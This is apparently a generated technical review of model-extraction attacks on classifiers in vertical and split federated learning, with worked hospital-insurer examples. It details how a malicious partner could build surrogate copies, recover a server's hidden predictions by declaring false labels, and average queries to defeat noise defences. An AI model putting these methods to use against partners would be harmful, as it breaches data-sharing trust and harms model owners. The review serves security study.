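# Model stealing by surrogate training in distributed learning, and the effect of partial access to modalities

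## What is there to steal when no party holds the whole model?

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a machine-learning model that its owner keeps secret. The usual victim is a company that sells predictions over the internet. An attacker sends it inputs, collects the answers and trains their own model on the pairs. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, counted 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers. In the standard setting, one owner holds the entire model and the attacker is an outsider who holds none of it. In some forms of distributed learning, however, several organisations each hold a piece of the model and their own kind of data, and the potential thief is one of these partners.

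Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, a scan for instance, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list; the class with the highest probability is its answer. At some inputs the answer tips from one class to another, and these inputs make up the decision boundary. The original is the target model, and the attacker's copy is the surrogate model (some papers write "substitute"). If f is the target and f̂ the surrogate, the attack looks like an ordinary training problem, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, write roughly like this:

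choose f̂ to minimise the sum of ℓ(f̂(x), f(x)) over all inputs x that the attacker has tried,

where ℓ measures how far apart two outputs are. The target's answers take the place that correct labels have in normal training.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives two motives for copying a model. One is theft, since collecting the data, finding a good design and training the model all cost money. The other is reconnaissance, since an attacker can look inside the copy for inputs that will fool the original.

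### Which kinds of federated learning leave something to steal

In federated learning, parties train a model together without sharing their raw data. What each party has after training depends on how the data are divided among them. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main cases.

In horizontal federated learning the parties hold the same features of different cases, like two hospitals that run the same tests on different patients. In every round a server sends out the current model, each client trains it a little on its own data and returns the update, and the server combines the updates. At the end every client has the whole model, so there is nothing left to extract. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, point out that a malicious client can get the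 model just by joining. Zhao and colleagues discuss this form of federated learning in their survey, and the dangers they list there are mostly leaks of the clients' private data.

In vertical federated learning, by contrast, the parties hold different features of the same cases. For example, a bank knows a customer's transactions and a web shop knows the same customer's purchases. The features often also differ in modality, meaning the kind of data, such as images, sound recordings, text or tables of measurements. Each party trains a part of the model that fits its own features. According to *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), each party ends up with a shared global model in horizontal federated learning, but only a local model in vertical federated learning. No party can make a full prediction alone, so the parties have to cooperate on every new case.

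Split learning is a closely related idea, defined by how the network is divided, not how the data is. The parties cut one neural network at a layer called the cut layer, and each side trains its own part. The parties can all hold the same kind of data. In the split federated learning that Li and colleagues study, for example, all clients hold the same kind of images and share the lower layers, while the server keeps the upper ones. Split learning on vertically divided data is the usual form of vertical federated learning with neural networks. In a simpler form, the server only applies a fixed function to what the clients send, so it has no trained model to copy.

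Hybrid federated learning divides both the cases and the features among the parties. For example, ten cities might each have a hospital and an insurer. The hospital and insurer in each city train a model vertically, and a server periodically averages the ten hospitals' parts with each other and the ten insurers' parts with each other. Every hospital then has the same hospital part but lacks the insurers' part, which it would have to steal to get the whole model, as in the vertical case.

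Researchers disagree about how much of this exists outside the laboratory. Liu and colleagues wrote that commercial projects had grown significantly, citing WeBank, a Chinese bank that builds risk models with an invoice agency. Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, found that very few systems had reached real use. They also treated each database in a corpus built from Wikidata as a party and checked how well the records of potential partners matched. Only 0.2% of the pairs matched fully, although most existing methods assume a full match. Wikidata databases are a rough substitute for those of banks and hospitals, so the exact figure is weak evidence. Still, it is probably rarer than most papers suggest for every party to have records of every case.

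### One training step

Suppose a hospital holds chest scans and an insurer holds claims records on the same patients. A research institute knows whether each past patient was back in hospital within a year, the outcome all three want to predict. The hospital and the insurer are clients (often called "passive parties" in the literature), and the institute is the server, or "active party".

Write x1 for a patient's scan and x2 for the record. The hospital has a bottom model h1, which turns a scan into an embedding, a list of, say, 64 numbers. The insurer has a bottom model h2 for records. The server has the top model g, which takes both embeddings and returns a prediction. With K clients in place of two, the joint model is

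f(x) = g(h1(x1), h2(x2), ..., hK(xK)).

Before training starts, the parties must find out which patients they have in common. They use a cryptographic technique, private set intersection, that reveals the shared patients and none of the others. Then they repeat the following step many times, here in the version that Liu and colleagues describe:

1. The hospital runs a batch of scans through h1 and sends the embeddings z1 = h1(x1) to the server. The insurer does the same with the records of the same patients and sends z2 = h2(x2).
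2. The server computes the prediction g(z1, z2) and compares it with the known outcome y. The result is the loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse.
3. The server works out how L depends on its own parameters ψ and moves them a small step in the direction that lowers it: ψ becomes ψ − η·∂L/∂ψ, where η sets the size of the step.
4. The server sends ∂L/∂z1 to the hospital and ∂L/∂z2 to the insurer. These are gradients at the cut layer. For each patient the hospital receives 64 numbers, one for every number in the embedding, and each tells it how the loss would change if that entry rose slightly.
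5. The hospital applies the chain rule, ∂L/∂θ1 = ∂L/∂z1 · ∂z1/∂θ1, to find out how to change its own parameters θ1, and changes them. The insurer does likewise.

The fourth step matters most if the hospital is trying to steal the model. The hospital never sees the top model, the outcome or the insurer's embedding, but ∂L/∂z1 depends on all three, and the hospital receives it patient by patient, round after round. The server gets more direct information, because it receives the output of both bottom models for every patient.

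| Party | Holds | Sees | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (client) | Scans, bottom model h1 | Gradients for its own embeddings; in some systems the final predictions | Top model g, bottom model h2, records, the insurer's embeddings, outcomes |
| Insurer (client) | Records, bottom model h2 | Gradients for its own embeddings; in some systems the final predictions | Top model g, bottom model h1, scans, the hospital's embeddings, outcomes |
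| Institute (server) | Top model g, outcomes | Both embeddings of every patient, all predictions | Bottom models h1 and h2, scans, records |

The table shows a protocol without encryption, but real arrangements differ. According to Wu and colleagues, the most common one has only two parties. If the hospital also ran the server, it would hold the scans, h1, g and the outcomes, and only the insurer's part would be left to copy. The table also omits resources a party has from outside the protocol. Yu and colleagues list several, including knowledge of a partner's network design and a small set of labelled cases from the same field (auxiliary data). An attacker can use all this without breaking any rules. The mildest attacker in their scheme, called "semi-honest", follows the protocol but studies the messages it receives.

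### Three possible targets

One possible target is the top model g, and the natural attacker is a client. With a good copy of g, the hospital would know how the institute weighs scans against records. But it could not do much with that copy on a new patient unless it also had an embedding of that patient's record.

Another target is a bottom model that belongs to someone else. The server is better placed than a client to steal one because it sees the bottom model's outputs, but it usually lacks the inputs. The institute has thousands of embeddings of scans but no scans, so it needs scans from elsewhere to train a surrogate of h1. A client can also try to steal another client's bottom model, but in the plain protocol the hospital never sees the insurer's embeddings.

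The most valuable target is the joint function f, from all modalities to the prediction. Anyone with a working copy of f can leave the partnership and predict alone, provided they can get scans and records. An attacker who wants only the predictions can copy f without copying its parts. Suppose the hospital's bottom model, h1, output its 64 numbers in reverse order and the top model, g, were adjusted to match. Both models would have changed, but every prediction would stay the same. A perfect copy of f therefore need not contain h2 or g in any recognisable form.

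As Yu and colleagues point out, an attacker going after any of the three targets controls only part of the input, whereas a customer of an online prediction service chooses all of it. The hospital can choose any scan, but the insurer supplies the matching record, so the hospital never controls a complete query. However, the hospital receives gradients, which a customer normally does not. Whether the gradients make up for the lack of control depends on the protocol and on which part of the model the attacker wants to steal.

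Stealing a model is also different from stealing data, and Yu and colleagues treat attempts to recover a partner's features or labels as separate attacks. The two are easy to confuse because both can use surrogates. For example, an attacker who has copied h1 can use the copy to work backwards from an embedding to the scan.

### What counts as a good copy

Jagielski and colleagues sort extraction by how close the copy must come. The most modest aim is accuracy: the surrogate should give the right answer as often as possible. Fidelity asks for something else, namely that the surrogate agree with the target, including where the target is wrong. On a set of test cases,

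accuracy = share of cases with f̂(x) = y,

fidelity = share of cases with f̂(x) = f(x).

Suppose a joint model gets 90 of 100 patients right. A surrogate that repeats all its answers has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity, while one that gets every patient right has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity. A surrogate that also gets 90 right but errs on ten different patients matches the target's accuracy, but its fidelity is 80% because the two models disagree on twenty patients. Accuracy is enough for a thief who wants to offer the same service, but someone who wants to find inputs that fool the original needs fidelity, since the copy has to fail where the original fails.

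The strictest realistic aim is functional equivalence, where f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible input, including unlikely ones. A functionally equivalent copy can still have different weights. In a network that uses the common ReLU activation, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged, so no one can distinguish the two networks from inputs and outputs alone.

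Functional equivalence is very hard to reach in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks, 3k neurons wide, that take an attacker on the order of p^k queries to extract, where p is the number of values an input can take. For 8-bit pixels p is 256, so a network 30 neurons wide would take about 10^24 queries. They built these networks to be difficult, and the result holds only for an attacker who sees nothing but outputs, unlike a partner who receives gradients or embeddings. Still, Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both note that practical attackers mostly settle for accuracy and fidelity.

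High fidelity doesn't guarantee that a surrogate matches its target in other respects. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) examines the whole set of surrogates that do almost equally well against the same target. On tabular data, medical images and text, surrogates with similar fidelity differed a good deal in other ways, such as how fairly they treated different groups of people. This happens because the attacker's queries reveal the target's behavior only at the points they cover, and many different models fit those points.

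In a divided model, a bottom model outputs a list of numbers rather than a class, so "the same answer" has to be defined differently. One can measure the distance between the copy's embeddings and the original's, or put the copy in place of the original in the joint model and count how many predictions change. The two measures can disagree because the top model may ignore large differences between embeddings, so a success rate for a stolen bottom model means little unless one knows which measure was used.

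### The claim about several modalities

The suggestion that several modalities make theft easier comes from a May 2025 survey of multimodal federated learning, which covers model stealing in one short paragraph. After contrasting horizontal and vertical learning, the survey argues that a party who sees consistent outputs over many queries can train a surrogate that approximates the decision boundary. It adds that in the multimodal case, partial exposure of several modalities "may allow an attacker to capture complementary representations" and so reconstruct the target's logic.

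"May allow" is a fair description of the evidence, because the survey gives no further argument and reports no experiment on the point. The one work cited in the paragraph supports a remark about centralised machine learning. The survey's table of representative attacks on multimodal vertical learning includes recovering features, reconstructing inputs from gradients and inferring labels, but not model stealing.

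The wording also leaves "exposure" undefined. A hospital that owns two modalities, such as scans and laboratory results, can feed any combination of them into its own bottom models and see what comes back. An institute that receives embeddings of scans and records also has contact with two modalities, but it can only look at what others send. These kinds of access are quite different, so evidence about one does not establish the effect of the other.

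Then there is the training protocol that the survey describes, which is unusually generous to the clients. In its idealised form each client trains for a full round on its own. At the end of the round all clients upload their embeddings, the server updates the top model, and then it sends every client the new top model together with everybody's embeddings. The clients also have copies of the labels. A more practical version works with small batches and a fixed number of local updates per round. (The survey also covers methods in which only the server has the labels and the clients receive gradients.)

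The hospital needs the top model, the outcomes and the insurer's embeddings to compute its own gradient. With copies of all three, it can take several training steps in a row without contacting the server. Castiglia, Das and colleagues (2022) describe a protocol of this type in *Compressed-VFL*, using a hospital, a bank and an insurance company as their example. They also compress the messages, which in their experiments cut traffic by more than 90% without a significant loss of accuracy. During the local steps, the hospital combines fresh embeddings of its own with a slightly outdated, compressed snapshot of everything else. Castiglia and colleagues assume that all parties may know the labels, which they consider acceptable for low-risk tasks such as predicting a credit score.

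Under such a protocol, the server sends out the top model every round, so the hospital already has it without an attack, apart from whatever the compression rounds off. The hospital also has the outcomes and the insurer's embedding of every training patient it has encountered. It does not see the insurer's bottom model or records. To predict alone for a new patient, the hospital would only have to replace h2.

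Other protocols reveal far less. In the vertical version of *Split learning for health* by Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), radiology and pathology centres send their embeddings to a diagnosis server, and in the basic design each client gets back only the gradients at the cut layer. In the standard procedure given in *LESS-VFL* (2023), a paper on choosing features for vertical learning, each party likewise receives derivatives only for its own embeddings. Vepakomma and colleagues also describe a U-shaped network for when the labels are too sensitive to share. The client holds the first and last layers and the server holds only the middle, so the client has part of what would otherwise be the top model without stealing it. The success of an attack by a client that receives the top model in every round is therefore very little evidence that the attack would work for the hospital in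 the table above, which gets 64 numbers per patient and perhaps a prediction.

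## How does a party turn observed outputs into a copy of the decision boundary?

Training a surrogate on a target model's outputs comes from attacks on online prediction services. A partner in vertical federated learning can do the same if the server returns predictions to the clients, but the partner controls only part of each input, which limits what the copy can contain.

### The training loop

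A typical attack runs in rounds:

1. Choose a batch of inputs.
2. Send them to the target and record the outputs.
3. Train the surrogate on all the pairs collected so far.
4. Measure the fidelity on pairs kept out of the training.
5. Choose new inputs, preferably where the surrogate is still unsure, and go back to step 2.

The attacker stops when the money for queries runs out or the fidelity no longer rises. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tests a version called "adaptive retraining", which uses the first batch of queries on random inputs and every later batch on inputs close to the surrogate's own decision boundary. Inputs far from the boundary should teach the attacker little, because both models probably agree on them already. Against logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into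 a probability, adaptive retraining matched the target on over 99% of tested inputs after an average of 827 queries, even though the target returned only class names. Against small neural networks, it did hardly better than random queries.

Random numbers can work as inputs to a model of a small table, but random pixels don't resemble the images a classifier has learned from. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) therefore sent ordinary photographs from public collections to classifiers built for other tasks, such as identifying bird species or stages of diabetic eye disease. They assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the target's training data or design. Random photographs from a different source still produced a copy that performed well, even when its architecture differed from the target's. They also made what they call a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis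 service for about $30.

Orekondy and colleagues also tried a learned strategy for choosing the photographs. It favours images on which the target is confident, images that make the answers more varied, and images that the surrogate still gets wrong. Adaptive retraining selects doubtful cases instead, but preferring confident answers makes sense here because someone who sends holiday pictures to a bird classifier must first find the few that contain birds. The strategy saved queries in some settings but not in all.

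An attacker with very little data can also create inputs. According to *D-ADD* (2025), one family of attacks starts from a few real images and repeatedly makes tiny changes to them, which traces the boundary but gives a less accurate copy than other attacks. Another family trains a generator to produce images for which the target and the surrogate give different outputs. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that two such attacks need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands.

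The hospital from the running example doesn't have this problem with scans, because it owns the scans on which the partners trained the joint model and lacks only the outcomes. Jagielski and colleagues measured how much this position helps an attacker, using ordinary single-owner image classifiers. The attacker had the target's training images without labels and queried only some of them. For the rest, a technique called MixMatch let the surrogate train on its own predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 250 queries gave a fidelity of 88.8%. Without the unqueried images, fidelity was 53.6% with 250 queries and 87.4% with 4,000. An outsider is unlikely to have the training images, but a client already has the training data in its own modality.

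### Labels, probabilities and logits

How many queries an attacker needs depends heavily on what the target returns. The poorest answer is a label, the name of the most likely class. Many services also return a probability for every class. Behind the probabilities are the logits, raw numbers z_k (one for each class k), which the last step of the classifier converts into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

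Each type of output has its own loss ℓ for training the surrogate, whose probabilities and logits are p̂_k and ẑ_k:

| Output | Usual loss for one input |
|---|---|
| Label t | −log p̂_t |
| Probabilities | Σ_k p_k log(p_k / p̂_k) |
| Logits | Σ_k (z_k − ẑ_k)² |

The loss for labels is small when the surrogate assigns a high probability to the class the target predicted. The loss for probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It equals the cross-entropy, −Σ_k p_k log p̂_k, plus a term that depends only on the target. The attacker cannot change that term, so minimising the cross-entropy leads to the same surrogate, and Orekondy and colleagues train theirs this way. If the target assigns all its probability to one class, the cross-entropy reduces to the loss for labels.

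To see what a probability adds, take two patients whom the joint model expects back in hospital, one with probability 0.51 and the other with 0.99. The label is the same for both. With the probabilities, the attacker knows that the first patient is almost on the boundary and the second is far from it. With two classes one can work with a single logit,

z = log(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0.04 for the first patient and 4.6 for the second. The boundary is at z = 0. If the model is linear, dividing the size of z by the length of the weight vector gives the exact distance to the boundary. A label gives only the side.

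Logits reveal no more about the decision boundary than a full list of exact probabilities. The logarithm of p_1/p_2 equals z_1 − z_2, so the probabilities fix every difference between logits, and adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change which class has the highest. In practice, logits help when probabilities are rounded. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99999 both become 1.000 at three decimals, while the corresponding logit differences, 9.2 and 11.5, remain easy to tell apart.

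The gap between labels and probabilities is much larger, as the average query counts from Tramèr and colleagues show:

| Target | Queries with probabilities | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (full agreement) | about 2,050 (close match) |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 (full agreement) | 26,000 (over 99.9% agreement) |
| Neural network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 (over 99.9% agreement) | 108,200 (about 99% agreement) |

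The 2,050 queries in the first row come from an older method, line search. It starts with two inputs that the model labels differently, queries the point halfway between them, and keeps the half whose ends still have different labels. Twenty steps shrink the interval containing the boundary about a millionfold, but this locates only one boundary point, and the attacker needs many. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker doesn't need to search, because each answer gives an equation in the unknown weights. A model with d input features has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them.

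A surrogate can learn as well from the target's few highest probabilities as from the full list. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, using about 130,000 public images as queries. Their larger surrogate had the right class among its top five guesses 84.8% of the time when trained on all 1,000 probabilities, and 85.0% when trained on only the five highest. When trained on the public images' own labels instead, it reached 83.5%.

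Logits make an exact copy possible for a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. Jagielski and colleagues use the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. The logit changes linearly along a straight line through the input space, except at kinks where a neuron switches on or off. The change of slope at a kink gives that neuron's incoming weights, apart from their scale and sign. Once the attacker has worked out the signs and knows the first layer, ordinary least squares gives the second. The attack needs 64-bit logits and inputs that the attacker can choose freely.

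### A worked example with two parties

Suppose the hospital's embedding has only two numbers, a1 and a2, and the server's top model adds them up as follows:

z = 2·a1 − a2 + c.

Here c is the contribution from the insurer's record. It varies by patient, and the hospital never sees it. For one patient, c is 0.5. The hospital knows that the model is linear but not that its weights are 2 and −1.

The hospital asks for three predictions on this patient. Each time the insurer sends the same embedding, while the hospital sends a different one:

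| Hospital sends (a1, a2) | Probability returned | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The first answer gives c = 0.5. The second is 2 higher than the first and the third is 1 lower than the first, so the weights of a1 and a2 are 2 and −1. This is the equation-solving attack of Tramèr and colleagues with d = 2. For this patient, the hospital now has the complete boundary, which is the line a2 = 2·a1 + 0.5.

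Then a new patient arrives with an insurance record that the hospital has never seen. The hospital knows the direction of the boundary a2 = 2·a1 + c but not its position, because c is unknown. Suppose the scan gives a1 = 0.5 and a2 = 0, and the true c is −1.5. The joint model's logit is −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38. If the hospital reuses the old c of 0.5, it gets a logit of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, which puts the patient on the wrong side of the boundary.

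One query about the new patient would reveal c, since the hospital can subtract 2·a1 − a2 from the logit. But the same query returns the prediction the hospital wanted, so the stolen weights are of very little use while the partnership lasts. After it ends, the hospital cannot find c for anyone new. It can guess a typical c, and how well that works depends on how much the record adds to the scan.

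Making the three queries means departing from the protocol, under which the hospital sends the embedding of the actual scan once per patient. A hospital that follows the protocol gets one equation per patient, but each patient also adds a new unknown c. With 1,000 patients there are 1,000 equations and 1,002 unknowns, so the hospital can't solve for the weights exactly. It can still fit a linear model to the logits and treat c as random noise, which gives good estimates of the weights if c is unrelated to the scan.

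The missing record is often correlated with the scan, because patients with worse scans tend to have larger claims. In the extreme case where c = 0.5 + a1 for every patient, the fit gives a1 a weight of 3, when the true weight is 2. The larger weight makes the surrogate a bad copy of the top model, but it may improve predictions, because it includes what can be inferred from the scan about the missing record.

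Real top models are usually nonlinear, so the insurer's embedding can change the boundary's direction as well as shift it. Suppose the weight of a1 were 2 + b, where b also comes from the record. The three queries would reveal the line's direction for that patient, but another patient's line could have a different one.

### What "consistent" means

In the 2025 survey of multimodal federated learning, "consistent outputs" must mean that the same input produces the same output. If the outputs differ, the attacker's input-output pairs conflict, and the surrogate learns some average of them.

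In a divided model, "the same input" has to include every party's part. The hospital may send the same embedding for two patients and get 0.38 for one and 0.82 for the other because the other parties' records for those patients differ. The joint model can therefore look erratic to the hospital even when it is perfectly consistent. A client can count on consistent outputs only when the other parties' inputs stay fixed, as they did in the three queries above.

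Even then the answers can vary or lose detail, and the effect on the copy depends on the cause.

Suppose the server adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every logit. The hospital finds the weight of a1 by subtracting one answer from another, so its estimate is off by about 0.7, which is a lot for a weight of 2. If it repeats both queries 100 times and averages the answers, the error shrinks to about 0.07. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes an attack that used duplicated queries to get past differential privacy, a technique that protects data with calibrated random noise. The server can prevent simple averaging by giving repeated inputs the same noise. The hospital might then send slightly different inputs, for which the true answers are almost equal but the noise is new.

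Repeating a query does not help against rounding, because the answer is the same each time. With probabilities rounded to two decimals (0.62, 0.92 and 0.38), the hospital would calculate weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a c of 0.49. With one decimal it would get 1.79, −0.81 and 0.41, which is still a usable copy. Rounding to a whole number leaves only the label. Rounding loses the most information far from the boundary, where two decimals turn every logit above 5.3 into a probability of 1.00. An attacker who stays near the boundary loses much less.

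Tramèr and colleagues tested how rounding confidence values affects an attack on multiclass logistic regression. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one using labels alone. Some decision trees resisted the attack better, because it uses the exact confidence value to identify which branch an input reached, and rounding can give several branches the same value.

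If the model is still in training, its parameters change between queries, and neither averaging nor more decimal places can correct for that. Suppose the hospital sends (0, 0) early on, when c is 0.5 and the weight of a1 is 2, and gets a logit of 0.5. Some rounds later, when c has fallen to 0.1 and the weight has risen to 2.2, it sends (1, 0) and gets 2.3. The hospital subtracts the two logits and concludes that the weight is 1.8, although it was 2 at the first query and 2.2 at the second. Collecting more input-output pairs can make the estimate worse if most of them are old.

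The hospital could drop old pairs, send its queries within a short period, or wait until the model has nearly stopped changing. (The gradients a client receives drift in the same way.) The attacks by Tramèr, Orekondy, Jagielski and their colleagues all targeted finished models, so an attack during training probably needs more queries than they report. The parties still have to cooperate on every new case after training, so the hospital can get a stable target by waiting until then.

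### How much a pretrained surrogate helps

An attacker can start from a network that has already learned to recognise shapes and textures from other pictures, rather than from random weights. This network needs the target's answers only to learn how the target classifies pictures. Ahamed, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack*, tested how many queries this saves when the target was trained by federated learning.

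They trained image classifiers with five or ten clients, and also centrally for comparison. Half of each training set went into the target, and the attacker used images from the other half as queries. The surrogate trained on the predictions that came back, starting either from scratch or from a pretrained network. For a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained by ten clients on CIFAR-10, the fidelity was:

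| Queries | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 52.8% | 69.0% |
| 10,000 | 58.8% | 69.9% |
| 20,000 | 66.6% | 73.5% |
| 25,000 | 68.4% | 74.2% |

The pretrained surrogate did slightly better with 5,000 queries than the one trained from scratch did with 25,000. Pretraining helps most when the task is hard and queries are scarce. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it added only 3.5 points with 5,000 queries and less than one point with 25,000, because the surrogate trained from scratch was already close to 90%.

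Ahamed and colleagues also write that their best CIFAR-10 surrogate, with an accuracy of 76.1%, nearly matched a target at 76.5%. But their results table lists 82.4% for that surrogate's ten-client target, so the copy was about six points short. The best surrogate of the centrally trained target did come within half a point of its target's 76.2%.

The "federated" in the title refers to horizontal federated learning, and the attacker was an outside customer who sent complete images to the finished product. Surrogates trained from scratch performed about the same whether five clients, ten clients or a single owner had trained the target. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining reduces the number of queries needed, but it does not test theft by a partner. A partner such as the hospital also has a head start, because its bottom model has already been trained to extract useful features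 from scans during the joint training.

### Many surrogates fit the same answers

In the linear example, three answers left exactly one solution because the hospital knew the model's form. Recorded answers never constrain a neural network surrogate that tightly. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained surrogates on the same Fashion-MNIST answers, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the images. The copies agreed with each other on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67% of images altered to fool the target, and 60% of random-pixel images. Fixing the random choices raised agreement on the test images only to 93.7%, because small irregularities in the graphics processors' arithmetic were enough to make the training runs diverge.

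Where two copies disagree, at least one of them must differ from the target, but the recorded answers don't show which. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites the 93.4% as the maximum fidelity for an attacker who knows the training data and all the settings, but this is not a general limit, since Jagielski and colleagues themselves reached 97.6% on photographs of house numbers. The 93.4% figure shows that a large part of the remaining error can come from randomness in the attacker's own training rather than a lack of queries.

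For their study of model multiplicity, Baltz and colleagues extracted one surrogate per attack and dataset and then produced thousands of variants of it by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units. They used two measures to compare the variants with the original surrogate:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one variant gives a different answer.
- *Discrepancy* is the share of cases on which the most deviant single variant differs.

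On a set of chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia, fidelity to the target stayed around 96% throughout, but the ambiguity was about 0.3 with the fewest units switched off and over 0.7 with the most. In the latter case, at least one good surrogate contradicted the original surrogate on nearly three quarters of the X-rays. The discrepancy still remained below 0.044, because each variant differed from the original on only a few X-rays, and those X-rays changed from one variant to the next.

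The ambiguity figure overstates the problem, because a case counts as ambiguous if even one of the 5,000 variants disagrees, and adding variants can only raise the figure. The discrepancy is more useful for a thief, who has only one copy. Choosing another variant would change at most about 4% of the diagnoses. However, all the variants are closely related to one surrogate, so Baltz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative. Surrogates with different architectures might well disagree more.

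The experiments measure disagreement case by case but don't sort the cases by their distance from the queries, so they don't directly test the proposed explanation that many models fit the queried points. The drop from 93% to 60% in the experiment by Jagielski and colleagues supports that explanation better.

The multimodal survey's idea that an attacker reconstructs the target's logic is therefore hard to accept, if "logic" means how the target weighs its evidence. A high-fidelity surrogate may weigh the evidence differently and still give the same answers except in unusual cases.

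For example, suppose that in the linear example a1 comes from a scan and a2 from a laboratory test, that the hospital owns both, and that a1 = a2 for every patient it has queried. The true weights are 2 and −1. For these patients 2·a1 − a2 equals a1, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit every answer equally well. But for a new patient with a1 = 0 and a2 = 1, if c = 0.5, the target's logit is −0.5 and the surrogate's is 1.0, so the two models give opposite answers. Querying more patients with a1 = a2 would never expose the error. To find it, the hospital has to vary the two inputs separately, for example by pairing one patient's scan with another patient's laboratory result.

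## Can a client copy the server's part from gradients alone?

Model stealing attacks on prediction services need the target's predictions. During joint training, a server can withhold its predictions, but it has to return gradients because the clients cannot update their own layers without them. Li and colleagues tested whether a client in split federated learning can steal the server's upper layers using only these gradients.

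### What the client knows and receives

Ten hospitals might each have chest scans and know which of their patients came back within a year, while a technology company supplies the computing power. Each hospital runs a copy of the lower layers, h, and the company runs the upper layers, g. A training step works as in the running example, except that each hospital sends the correct labels along with its embeddings. At the start of every epoch (one pass through the training data), the company's server averages the ten copies of h and sends the average back, so each hospital has lower layers trained on all ten hospitals' scans.

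This arrangement makes model stealing easier than the one between the hospital, the insurer and the research institute. Here a client holds the complete input and also the labels, which in vertical federated learning usually stay with the server. The server never sees the scans, so it cannot check the labels, and a malicious client can use the same scan ten times with ten different labels and compare the gradients.

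Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all of h, the architecture of g, and the loss function, but not the weights of g. The attacker receives no probabilities or predicted classes. They vary the attacker's data, which is either random noise alone, auxiliary images that resemble the training data, or a small part of the training data.

In a further test, the server did answer prediction queries, and existing attacks, including Knockoff Nets, produced very accurate copies even when most of the layers were on the server. The attacker queried the server with pictures from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred other classes. This result is the reason for the rule that the server must not answer prediction queries.

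### How much a gradient gives away

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient with respect to x is w, so a single query reveals every weight. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, reports that under certain independence assumptions, on the order of m·log m gradient queries recover a ReLU network with one hidden layer of m neurons. With labels alone, the number of queries grows at least as fast as m times the number of inputs. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Li and colleagues note that in the two-layer case, gradients leave some signs undetermined. Determining them requires predictions, which the server in their setting withholds.

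Those results are about gradients of the model's output, but a client in split learning receives gradients of the loss, which also depend on the label. Take the linear top model from before, z = 2·a1 − a2 + 0.5, and the embedding (0, 0), for which the probability p is 0.622. The gradient of the loss is (p − y)·(2, −1), where y is the label. If the client declares y = 1, it gets (−0.755, 0.378). If it declares y = 0, it gets (1.245, −0.622). Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives (2, −1), the exact weights. The ratio of the second gradient's length to the first's is p to 1 − p, so the client can also work out p, which the server never meant to disclose.

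The same thing happens with more classes and a nonlinear top model. Let r_k be the gradient that comes back for one embedding when the client declares class k, and let s_k be the gradient of the k-th logit. With the usual cross-entropy loss,

r_k = Σ_j p_j s_j − s_k.

Multiply each r_k by p_k and add them up. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the two terms cancel:

Σ_k p_k r_k = 0.

A client that has collected the gradients for all ten classes can look for ten weights that sum to 1 and make the weighted sum of the gradients zero. Because each gradient has 64 numbers, there is normally only one solution, which is the server's prediction.

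This requires exact gradients and a server that treats every copy of the embedding identically, without switching neurons off at random or mixing the cases in a batch. The client must also send nine false labels for every true one, which disturbs the training. None of the attacks Li and colleagues tested uses the identity. If it works in a real system, a ban on prediction queries protects much less than it appears to, and Li and colleagues' results understate what a client can do.

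### The five attacks

All five attacks keep the client's own h and train new upper layers ĝ from random starting weights. They differ mainly in what ĝ learns from.

*Craft-ME* creates training images. The attacker starts from random pixels, picks a class, and sends the image's embedding to the server with that class as its label. It then backpropagates the returned gradient through h to the pixels and updates them to reduce the loss. After 20 or 50 such steps, the server's model assigns the image to the chosen class, and the attacker stores the image with its label. Using 20 steps worked better than 50, probably because a budget of 100,000 queries then yields 5,000 images instead of 2,000.

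*GAN-ME* uses the server's gradients to train a generator, a network that turns random numbers and a class label into an image. The images never look natural. The generator also tends to produce nearly identical images for a given class, so Li and colleagues add a term that rewards variety.

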